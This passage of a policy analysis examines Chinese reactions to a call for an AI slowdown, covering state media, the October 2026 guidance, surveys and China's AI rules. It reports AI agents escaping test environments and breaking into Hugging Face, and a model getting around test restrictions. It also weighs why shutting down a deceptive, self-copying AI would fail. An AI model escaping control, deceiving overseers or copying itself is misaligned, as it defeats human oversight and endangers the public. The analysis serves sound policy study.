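The threat in these narratives could be AI or China, since the question mentioned both. Xinhua named AI as the threat in its Chinese headline, while the Global Times that night put "fearmongering over China" in the headline of Chen's article. Guo more likely meant China, because Xi Jinping had himself spoken in July about preventing loss of control, and a spokesperson would hardly call that fearmongering. If so, Guo was objecting to the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous rather than dismissing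 Amodei's warning.

### A milder answer than the state media's

Guo's one argument was that confrontation damages global governance. The same argument appears in the previous day's Global Times commentary, after several much harsher ones. Guo did not accuse anyone of Cold War thinking, containment or protecting profits. He also did not name Amodei or the United States, or mention chips or distillation.

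Some foreign headlines made the Chinese government's answer sound more aggressive than it was. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported it accurately for the Associated Press in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, but "hits back" is a strong description of three sentences that do not mention the CEO. They also noted that the Trump–Xi meeting was ten days away, which gave a diplomat good reason to be mild.

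Guo had been much blunter in April, when the US government accused China of taking the intellectual property of American AI laboratories. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that he called those claims "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop its technological coercion. His tone may have changed in September because of the approaching summit. It may also have changed because he was answering a question about a private executive, whose main proposal the American president had already dismissed.

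### The Commerce Ministry and distillation

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American agencies' distillation accusations of 8 September as baseless and called them "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Neither remark addresses the agencies' specific allegations, such as Chinese companies buying access to American models through grey-market resellers.

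The ministry's statement came before Amodei's essay. Stan was therefore wrong to present the line about hegemony as a verdict on the essay, and to mock the ministry for treating "a chief executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy". The ministry does not appear to have commented on the essay.

This error made Beijing look angrier about the proposed slowdown than it was. Without the Commerce Ministry's statement, the government's direct response to Amodei consists of Guo's three sentences.

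The News International also cites Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who says Beijing finds it ironic that Washington asks for collaboration while limiting the computing power that collaboration would need. This is a better objection than "hegemony", but it applies more strongly to joint research than to a slowdown, because two countries can agree to train fewer large models without sharing chips.

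### The guidance of 9 October

Twenty-seven days after the essay appeared, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* ("Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces"), published by Xinhua (2026). Such a joint document has far more authority than a spokesperson's remark. "New quality productive forces" is Xi's term for growth that comes from new technology and higher productivity instead of from adding labour and investment.

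The document is a plan for the whole economy, with 19 measures covering subjects including grain harvests, shipbuilding, carbon trading, nuclear fusion and the pay of university researchers. Only the tenth is devoted to AI. Yicai's *中共中央、国务院：全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026) reproduced that measure by itself seven minutes after Xinhua released the full text, and on its own the measure is easy to mistake for an AI strategy.

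Three of the four sentences in the tenth measure promote AI. Officials are to use AI to transform traditional industries and speed up the use of smart cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots. They are to accelerate innovation, achieve breakthroughs in "basic theory and core technologies", and improve the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. They are also to push AI into every industry and set up national pilot bases, where companies can test technologies that have left the laboratory but are not yet in mass use.

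The last sentence calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

Other measures in the document also promote AI. They call for a national network of computing power, list embodied AI among the industries of the future, and say AI should lead a change in how scientists do research and make them more efficient. Its drafters probably had drug discovery and new materials in mind more than self-improving models, but the measure on science makes no exception for using AI to do AI research, the use that worries Amodei most.

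| Force of the wording | Provisions that bear on AI |
|---|---|
| Ordered | Faster innovation, technical breakthroughs, use in all industries; monitoring, warning and emergency systems |
| Encouraged | More research spending by small technology companies; companies leading national research projects |
| Forbidden | Misuse of policies in the name of new productive forces; speculative bubbles and blind chasing of novelty |
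| Not mentioned in the AI measure | Limits on training, tests before release, capability thresholds, any speed for frontier development |

Most of the orders are for officials. Chinese "opinions" of this kind set priorities, which ministries and provinces then turn into budgets, plans and rules. The AI measure sets no specific rules for a company such as DeepSeek, including any deadline for building a stronger model or any ban on building one.

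The prohibitions are the closest the document comes to slowing AI development. Xinhua's *中共中央、国务院印发《关于发展新质生产力的意见》* (2026), the official summary, warns officials that they will answer for major losses caused by rushing into the same projects or investing blindly. The full text also tells emerging industries to avoid exhausting, "involution-style" competition. These rules might stop a city from building a data centre that nobody needs. But they target wasteful spending, so a well-funded laboratory could obey all of them and still train models as fast as its chips allowed.

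### Monitoring, warning and emergency response

The risk provision does not name an agency, set a deadline or define an emergency, so its effect depends on what ministries do with it. Such a system might have helped during the July break-in at Hugging Face. Monitoring could have detected OpenAI's agents leaving their test environment, a warning could have reached Hugging Face before the damage spread, and an emergency team could have cut the agents off.

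But such a system mostly applies once a dangerous model exists. Amodei's proposed capability checkpoints would apply earlier, before a model is released. A Chinese regulator who received a serious warning might well delay a release, but the October text does not require this.

In mid-September, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks set up quickly, so that the technology could develop in a healthy and orderly way. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so he may have been thinking of spies and saboteurs as much as misaligned models.

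The October guidance reused earlier wording. In Shanghai in July, Xi had called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and he had done so in almost identical words at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The "AI Plus" campaign to spread AI through the economy, which gives the tenth measure its title, dates from 2024. The guidance is therefore weak evidence that Beijing was answering Amodei, and somewhat better evidence that his essay had not changed Chinese policy.

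### A slower pace for some uses

Two weeks later the government did ask for restraint in the use of AI, but to protect jobs. On 23 October the State Council's General Office released guidelines on AI and employment, with 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The guidelines call for a way to assess AI's risks to jobs and more support for workers who have to change occupation.

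Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the guidelines also call for carefully managing the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI's use in labour-intensive industries. Sectors with labour shortages or dangerous work are to adopt it first. A clothing manufacturer might therefore be pressed to automate gradually, while a mine could go ahead at once.

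These guidelines are in tension with the 9 October instruction to push AI into every industry. They show that Beijing is willing to slow AI down where it sees a risk to social stability, which undercuts any claim that it objects to slowing AI on principle. But they regulate how employers use AI, and would not stop Moonshot from training a model ten times as capable as Kimi K3. The government referred to pace in relation to factories, but its AI measure of 9 October did not do so for frontier models.

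### What Beijing offers instead

China offers international institutions and principles as an alternative to a slowdown, most of which it was already promoting before September. Xi presented them on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a speech on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. He made four points (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference*, 2026) and called for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026).

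One of the four points was about risk. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control and that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology. He made the speech one day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems and four days before anyone outside OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so he had his own reasons for raising the subject.

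Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's writers explained that making AI trustworthy was "not to put shackles on" its development. Xi differs most clearly from Amodei in suggesting that better rules would let AI keep developing quickly. Amodei thinks models may soon improve faster than anyone can learn to control them, in which case development would have to slow down until control methods caught up.

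In the same speech, Xi criticized Washington without naming it. He said countries should jointly oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. Xinhua added in its commentary that technical barriers only widen gaps and increase risks. This means Beijing wants progress on governance to come with fewer export controls, while Amodei wants to keep the controls and negotiate anyway.

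The conference produced several documents, including an action plan for cooperation and development and another for the ethical governance of AI. The chair's statement favoured "agile governance", with stricter treatment for riskier uses and faster work on technical standards. As Xinhua describes them, none of these documents would cap what a model can do or how quickly a developer can improve it.

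China has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the 2025 conference and Beijing wanted to base in Shanghai. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, told reporters before this year's conference that China was carrying out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and using the conference as a platform for cooperation (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In August, Sun addressed a meeting in Xi'an on AI and human development, which the UN's deputy secretary-general attended (Sun, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, 2026).

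This programme appeals mainly to countries that fear being left without AI. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Xi proposed an "open source and inclusive AI initiative" at the BRICS summit in New Delhi and said China would lead the creation of an open-source AI community for the group. A government such as Indonesia's or Ethiopia's has obvious reasons to prefer this to an American plan that would reserve the best chips and models for friendly countries.

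It also makes a later slowdown harder, because no treaty between Washington and Beijing can recall weights that developers elsewhere have already downloaded. Xi's offer helps with unequal access to AI but does little about the danger of a model that no one can control, and may make that danger worse.

Even so, Chinese diplomats have accepted that people might one day have to stop an AI system. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official remarks of this kind. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and it chose the remarks to encourage people who want an agreement. In one of them, Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, called at the Security Council in 2023 for making sure that humanity can press a "stop button". He was asking for the ability to stop,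 much as the American employees who signed the July petition asked for the ability to slow down, and neither he nor they promised to use it.

### A refusal or silence

Forlini (2026), in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, writes that both leaders had rejected a slowdown. This is true of Trump, who said the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. Her evidence for Xi is Guo's remark about fearmongering, which does not mention slowing down. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, gave her better evidence. He told her that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that China does not need American permission "to accelerate or decelerate".

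Whether China refused depends on how one reads the proposal. If the proposal is that China should slow down alone, or while American chip controls stay in place, the October guidance amounts to a refusal. Less than a month after the essay, the Party and the cabinet told the whole bureaucracy to speed up AI innovation, and they attached no condition about frontier models.

The Chinese government has not commented, however, on a mutual slowdown with inspections. Nobody with the authority to offer such a deal had offered it. Amodei runs a company, and Trump had dismissed his plan by the time Guo spoke. The Chinese government had nothing to gain by agreeing, and a refusal would have made it look reckless just before a summit.

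Two comments hinted at what Beijing might want first. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", but that the two countries had not yet agreed on basic matters such as which models to test and how. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had said that substantive talks would require Washington to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

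The post also accused Anthropic of bad behaviour, and an account of this kind, like the Global Times, does not speak for the government. But two weeks later Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them of its rivals. A US law requiring them would have partly met the condition. Guo did not mention this part of the essay, and the Reuters reporter had not asked him about it.

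## Commentary on how Chinese views of AI catastrophe differ

In The New York Times on 27 September, Lily Kuo described widespread scepticism in China about Western warnings of an AI doomsday. Mamaev's *NYT* (2026) summarised her report the next day for the Russian state news site Vesti.

Kuo attributes the difference partly to confidence that, if an AI went rogue, the state could cut off the internet, black out the power and punish whoever was responsible. The authorities had locked down cities and controlled hundreds of millions of people during the pandemic. She also cites distrust, since warnings of doom can sound typically Western, or like a trick to stop Chinese companies from overtaking American ones, and cultural ideas about technology and nature. Jie Cai, a former AI safety researcher at Tsinghua University, told her that many people in the industry find the threats remote because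 they think AI is still at a very early stage, and that they are concentrating on capabilities and innovation.

Mamaev attributes the shutdown argument to "Beijing", and his subheading adds that China considers loss of control unlikely. This makes an opinion held by some people in China sound like government policy. But his article also mentions a new version of the government's AI safety framework, which takes loss of control seriously.

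### A DeepSeek researcher's fear of Anthropic

The most vivid evidence of distrust is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. He published it on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, and it went viral in China. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on a chip. He loves the work, but he expects AI to match or surpass him at it within six months to a year. After that, he thinks he will have to earn his living as a "mecha pilot" who directs AI agents.

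He carries on because he thinks stopping would achieve nothing. He writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training runs, other companies would build similar models and end his career anyway. Amodei usually gives much the same reason for building a technology he fears.

Liu thinks society may move towards one of two extremes. In the first, which he calls communism, AI greatly improves everyone's standard of living. In the second, which he names after the video game Cyberpunk 2077, a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He expects Anthropic to bring about the second, and he compares its control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap, and says this is why he has stayed at DeepSeek.

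Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that several prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. Comments on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites where Chinese technologists gather, were overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters called Amodei's talk of risk alarmist, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

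Liu fears losing his craft to AI, and he fears a company that would keep the technology for a few people. Neither fear involves a system that escapes human control. His remedy also suits that danger poorly, because no one can recall model weights once they are released.

Zhang thinks many Chinese readers cannot believe that Amodei means what he says. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul over the summer, she explained Amodei's case for export controls to a well-travelled Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. He was baffled that the case rested simply on a belief in democracy and in the power of AI, and asked whether there was really nothing else to it.

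In her account, political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain American behaviour, and search for a coordinated plot against China. She traces this habit to the Maoist decades. Chinese technologists, who had a different background, used to think that they and their American counterparts shared utopian hopes and commercial good sense, and they are furious to learn that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

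Her explanation fits most of the experts quoted in the Global Times, who attributed the essay to Anthropic's share sale or American hegemony. It explains less well why anyone would dismiss the danger itself. A reader who distrusts Amodei can ignore his opinions, but the July break-in happened regardless of his motives, and OpenAI disclosed it despite some damage to its own reputation.

Some Chinese experts treat the dangers of AI and Anthropic's motives as separate questions. Xiao Qian told the Global Times that Amodei was protecting his market, but she had argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should build trust in order to "address the existential risks of AI", according to MIRI.

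### A contest over who defines danger

In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, published in the newsletter China Tech Bite, Zhou (2026) argues that the American dispute over whether to speed up or slow down AI development hides a contest over who gets to define danger, write the rules and profit from them. The public, in Zhou's view, has no part in this contest and can only choose which executives to believe.

Zhou is as suspicious of the optimists as he is of Amodei. Jensen Huang of Nvidia suggested on 10 September that companies were creating demand by "manufacturing a problem". Four days later, Huang took a call from Trump on stage at a conference and thanked him for seeing through the trick. Zhou points out that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres, so Huang had a lot to lose from a slowdown.

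Zhou's best example is a partnership Anthropic announced on 18 September with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, would lead evaluations of Anthropic's models. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. An evaluator in that position has reasons to avoid offending the company it evaluates, even if it has a contractual right to publish.

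The essay is less convincing when it turns to donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz's philanthropic money also supports research on AI risk. One of the funders in this network, Coefficient Giving, increased its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Zhou treats such links as a sign that the people who warn of danger and the people who profit from AI belong to the same circle. The two groups do overlap, but a rich person who feared AI might well fund research on its risks and also invest in a company that promised to be careful. The links also don't show whether the research is any good, which can only be judged by reading it.

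### What the surveys ask

Surveys regularly find Chinese respondents much more positive about AI than Americans. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that in a 47-country KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites an even larger gap from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, where more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans.

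These questions are not about catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also sees a 5 percent chance of disaster could answer either way. Amodei, who has written at length about the good AI could do, might well give the same answer as the Chinese majority.

Asterisk adds that such questions can't distinguish enthusiasm from fear of being left behind. A clerk who dislikes AI but expects to lose her job without it may still tell a pollster it is beneficial.

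Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". They collected 1,028 valid responses in April 2024 through online forums open only to current students. About 17 percent agreed that AI could be such a threat, 64 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 44 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction.

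| Survey | Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2022 | Benefits of AI outweigh drawbacks | 78% | 35% |
| KPMG, 2025 | Benefits of AI outweigh risks | 69% | 35% |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | AI more beneficial than harmful | over 85% | under 45% |
| Students, 2024; YouGov, 2023 | AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree | 44% call it likely |
| Students, 2024; Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Rank of AI among causes of extinction | last | last |
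| Students, 2024; YouGov, 2023 | Worldwide pause of at least six months | 35% support | 58–61% support |

The gap between 17 and 44 percent is too large to be due to chance, but the figures come from elite students and ordinary adults who were surveyed a year apart with differently worded questions. Wording makes a large difference to these estimates. The research group Rethink Priorities, for example, got lower American estimates when it asked about extinction within 10 or 50 years. Both the students and the adults ranked AI below dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics as a possible cause of extinction.

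Some of the students' other answers conflict with the view that people in China are unworried about AI. Half of the students worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their own lives, compared with 72 percent of American adults surveyed by Rethink Priorities. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risk concerned them most, the students chose existential risk second most often, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Sixty-one percent disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and a third supported a pause, which their government has never proposed.

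*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports more recent views from a nine-country survey about military AI. Chinese respondents tended to agree with statements about both AI's benefits and its risks, averaging 5.24 for benefits and 4.56 for risks on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint. They agreed more strongly (5.49) that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

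Yet the same sample gave a fairly favourable 4.98 to an AI defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield without human intervention. People may support human control in principle but make an exception when they picture their own army defending itself. Some respondents may also just agree with whatever statement they read.

All these surveys were finished before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is unknown whether the summer's events changed Chinese opinion as they seem to have changed American politics.

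### Chinese scientists and officials who have warned of loss of control

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Leading Chinese figures later took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By June 2025 China had an AI safety institute, CnAISDA, which is a network. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the AI researcher Zeng Yi and the governance scholar Xue Lan.

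Zeng's warnings are as stark as Anthropic's. MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that the risk of AI causing human extinction exists in the short and long term. In 2024 he said a superintelligence might see humans "as humans see ants". He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks.

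Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, because such people can influence both policy and companies. Wong (2026), of the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that misaligned AI could threaten both China and the United States, and that they should assess the risk jointly.

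Officials usually speak more vaguely. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries over AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The regulators' technical documents are more explicit. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a safety framework that China issued in September 2024 under the guidance of its internet regulator. The framework said no one could rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said one of the revision's new principles was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

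The third version, from September 2026, also covers the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, it describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control.

Not every official is most concerned about loss of control. State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI risks on 13 September that doesn't mention extinction. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that he ranked threats to social stability first, mainly deepfakes and influence operations, and cyberthreats second.

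The heads of Chinese AI companies have said the least. On 13 September, the American writer Michael Parekh compared fourteen voices in a table, four of them in rows for China, by the main risk each one named, the remedy, the timescale and who should decide. Almost all the Americans feared loss of control and expected very powerful AI within a decade. The exceptions on risk were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who worried about concentrated power, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought the talk of doom was harmful. The Chinese rows gave no timescale, and Parekh concluded that China was not writing the same essays.

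This observation about essays is fair, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese founders believe because, as Wang explains, they have learned to leave large questions about society to the state. Jack Ma of Alibaba largely vanished from public view for years after he criticised financial regulators. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews, but he co-wrote a recent DeepSeek paper which, Thorbecke notes, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". The loudest warnings come from company heads in the United States but from academics and regulators in China, so a table of company leaders will leave out most of the Chinese ones.

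### Whether China could pull the plug

Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The shutdown argument applies that view to emergencies, and it offers a good plan for some accidents. The Chinese state controls its telecoms companies and its connections to the foreign internet far more tightly than most governments do. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, it cut off most internet access there for about ten months. The largest models also need racks of expensive chips, so a full copy of one could not run on a phone.

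But someone has to notice the rogue system, stop every copy before it spreads, and be willing to accept the losses from a shutdown. The first step failed in the July break-in, because no one at OpenAI knew for several days that its models had escaped. A more capable system might behave well until it had copied itself. If Yao is right that intelligent models will deceive people, officials who are able to shut a system down could see no reason to do it.

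If a single surviving copy could make more, investigators would have to find them all, which would be very difficult to do one by one. Suppose a system has made 1,000 copies of itself on different networks, and investigators have a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average they would miss ten, and their chance of finding all of them would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

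A blackout avoids this problem because it stops every computer in an area, whether or not anyone knows what is on it. But the files remain on the disks and could start running again when the power returns. The botnet that Amodei fears would also span many countries, and Beijing cannot switch off a data centre in Frankfurt. It could protect some Chinese networks by cutting them off from the rest of the world, but the botnet would keep running elsewhere.

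A national internet shutdown would do enormous damage even within China. Asterisk points out that people there who can't pay by phone can't pay at most shops. A shutdown would put everyone in that position and also disrupt hospitals, deliveries and factories. For it to work, officials would have to order it early, while the evidence was still uncertain. The government's October instruction to put AI into every industry will make that decision harder each year.

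The pandemic offers only limited reassurance as a precedent. China's lockdowns held the virus back for almost three years and caused great hardship, but the virus kept circulating and changing abroad. The government gave up most of the controls in December 2022, after more infectious variants had made them unworkable. A self-copying AI could also keep running abroad, and it could spread much faster than a disease. The third part of the plan, punishing whoever was responsible, might make developers more careful but would not stop a system that had already escaped control.

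Parekh instead draws reassurance from history. Machines surpassed people at flight in 1903, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and each time society wrote sensible rules after seeing the technology in use. Writing rules afterwards works when an early failure is small enough to learn from. A plane crash does not spread, but the American researchers are worried about a first serious AI failure that continues by itself.

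China's own regulators, in the 2024 framework, also described an AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself and seeks power. A shutdown is least likely to stop this kind of AI. The belief that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese specialists think, although it may be common among people who have thought less about the problem.

### Being behind, and being used to change

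Remarks by Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, support Jie Cai's explanation that catastrophe seems remote to people still trying to catch up. Xu wondered whether Chinese AI had advanced far enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies were debating. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". He accepted that the risks might be real, but his remedy is odd because it would bring the danger closer without making anyone better prepared for it.

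If the Chinese are calm about AI catastrophe mainly because their models trail the frontier, the calm should not last long. In the spring, the US government's testers estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind. With the same lag, Chinese developers would have models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face by about March 2027.

The danger may be less remote than Cai's colleagues think, and some of the same problems have already appeared. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment. Reuters says the environment belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke credits the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe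 it in other terms.

The cultural explanation is much harder to test. If Chinese ideas about technology and nature made people calm about AI, they should have had some effect on Zeng and Yao, who sound much like their American counterparts. Culture also changes slowly, while American politicians went from near indifference to drafting prison terms within days of Coxon's resignation. Whatever caused that shift could presumably cause a similar one in China.

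Asterisk gives a more concrete account, based on recent history. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in China's state sector, many of them in the industrial northeast. In the same decade the Pearl River Delta in the south grew rich. People concluded that no one could stop such changes and that each person had to keep up or be left behind. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies' offices for help installing the agent program OpenClaw.

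If this account is right, many Chinese people would see a call to slow AI down as more pointless than wrong. Memories of the layoffs should also make people in the northeast more anxious about AI than people in the south, which a survey could test. But Asterisk adds that the mentality has since spread across regions and classes, so finding no difference would not disprove the account.

### Whether China needs to be more afraid

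The American writer Noah Smith thinks the debate about AI safety needs both sceptics and China to be "properly scared". He has a point, since a government that does not believe in a danger will not do much to avoid it. But Chinese officials have already written down many of the same fears as Amodei. They do not seem to believe that the danger is close, or to trust that the Americans warning them about it are acting in good faith.

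More American warnings could make the second problem worse. Liu heard Amodei's message and concluded that Anthropic was the threat. Chinese researchers' own evidence, such as a DeepSeek model escaping from a test in Hangzhou, would be harder to dismiss. Private meetings may also do more than public essays. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to China in the spring on which the three American researchers argued for taking loss of control seriously and listened to their counterparts.

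Fear might not lead to a slowdown either. According to Reuters, Chen Yixin named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in his essay as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. A security minister who fears American models has good reason to want powerful Chinese ones. Smith's plan works only if Beijing comes to fear its own models about as much as American ones.

### What censorship and small samples hide

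Wang argues that debate about AI in China is quiet because of "control, not consent". Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". After Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticised a planned national internet ID, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. China also has few independent groups that could turn private worries into public pressure. Liu's post mostly praised the Chinese approach, but even he broke off his description of communism because he was worried about the censors.

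The censors have not suppressed the subject of extinction, though. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, the website of the Party newspaper Guangming Daily carried a Global Times report under a headline about a "doomsday warning". According to a translation by Cowhig (2026), the report said that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Wang also notes that writers can raise worries about scams and lost jobs in public, especially when they present them as part of responsible governance.

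Censorship probably distorts the shutdown argument more. Anyone who says publicly that a rogue AI might defeat the authorities is also saying that the Party could lose control of the country in an emergency. Few people in China would risk that in a newspaper interview, so the confidence Kuo found may be partly because no other answer was safe. Surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree. The students Corvino and Li surveyed gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, which could have made them cautious. They still chose surveillance as their greatest worry about AI, so at least some were probably frank.

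The samples have their own biases. Cai used to work on AI safety, so is hardly typical of the industry whose mood Kuo asked about. The people who praised Liu chose to comment on his post, and American visitors mostly meet Chinese experts who want to talk to Americans. Ipsos says its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. None of this evidence shows much about what a factory worker in Shenyang thinks, or what DeepSeek's engineers would say anonymously. No survey since July 2026 appears to have asked representative samples in both countries, in the same words, how likely they think people are to lose control of AI.

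## The argument that China already regulates AI

On 29 September The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, published *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* by Madeline Carr, who studies the international politics of cybersecurity. Carr (2026) argues that China already has an extensive system for regulating AI and that the American account has a "China-shaped hole". In her reading, Amodei's three-step plan makes China "the difficult final participant" in a system that the United States and its allies must create first.

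Asia Times reprinted the article a day later under the title *As US tech leaders call for rules on AI* and called this portrayal of China wrong in the subheading. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a New York magazine article, had already suggested in August that China was becoming the "default steward" of AI because Trump's America had left the job vacant.

Carr complains that American companies collect the profits from AI while other governments deal with the damage. She gives the example of an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian state healthcare service without permission. She doesn't recommend that other countries copy China's rules.

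She cites Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (January 2023) and generative AI (August 2023), and a safety framework from September 2026. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship.

### Recommendation algorithms

The 2022 rules cover software that selects, ranks or personalises what people see online, such as a video app choosing the next clip. They also cover systems that assign orders to delivery workers. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation from Stanford University, confirms Carr's account of the duties. Companies must check their algorithms regularly and let users switch off personalised recommendations. They must not get children addicted or charge customers unfairly different prices based on their habits,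 and they must protect workers' pay and rest.

Carr leaves out the political duties. Companies must also uphold "mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy" and display such material prominently on front pages and in lists of trending topics. An online news service needs a permit and may carry news only from state-approved sources.

Political concerns also determine which services must file. The requirement applies to those with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning they could influence or organise the public. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao advise companies to read this broadly, because almost any service that gives information to the public might qualify. The test doesn't consider how capable the underlying model is, so it covers a simple chatbot with a large audience but not a far more capable model used only by a company's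 own engineers.

A company that qualifies must send the CAC its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a summary for publication within 10 working days of starting its service. If the documents are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. The CAC, the police, and the industry and market regulators can inspect the company, which must give them data and technical help.

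For most breaches, including a failure to file, officials first issue a warning and order the company to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can stop it from posting new content and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but a suspension could lose it a lot of business. Other breaches fall under other laws, some of which carry larger fines.

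### Synthetic media

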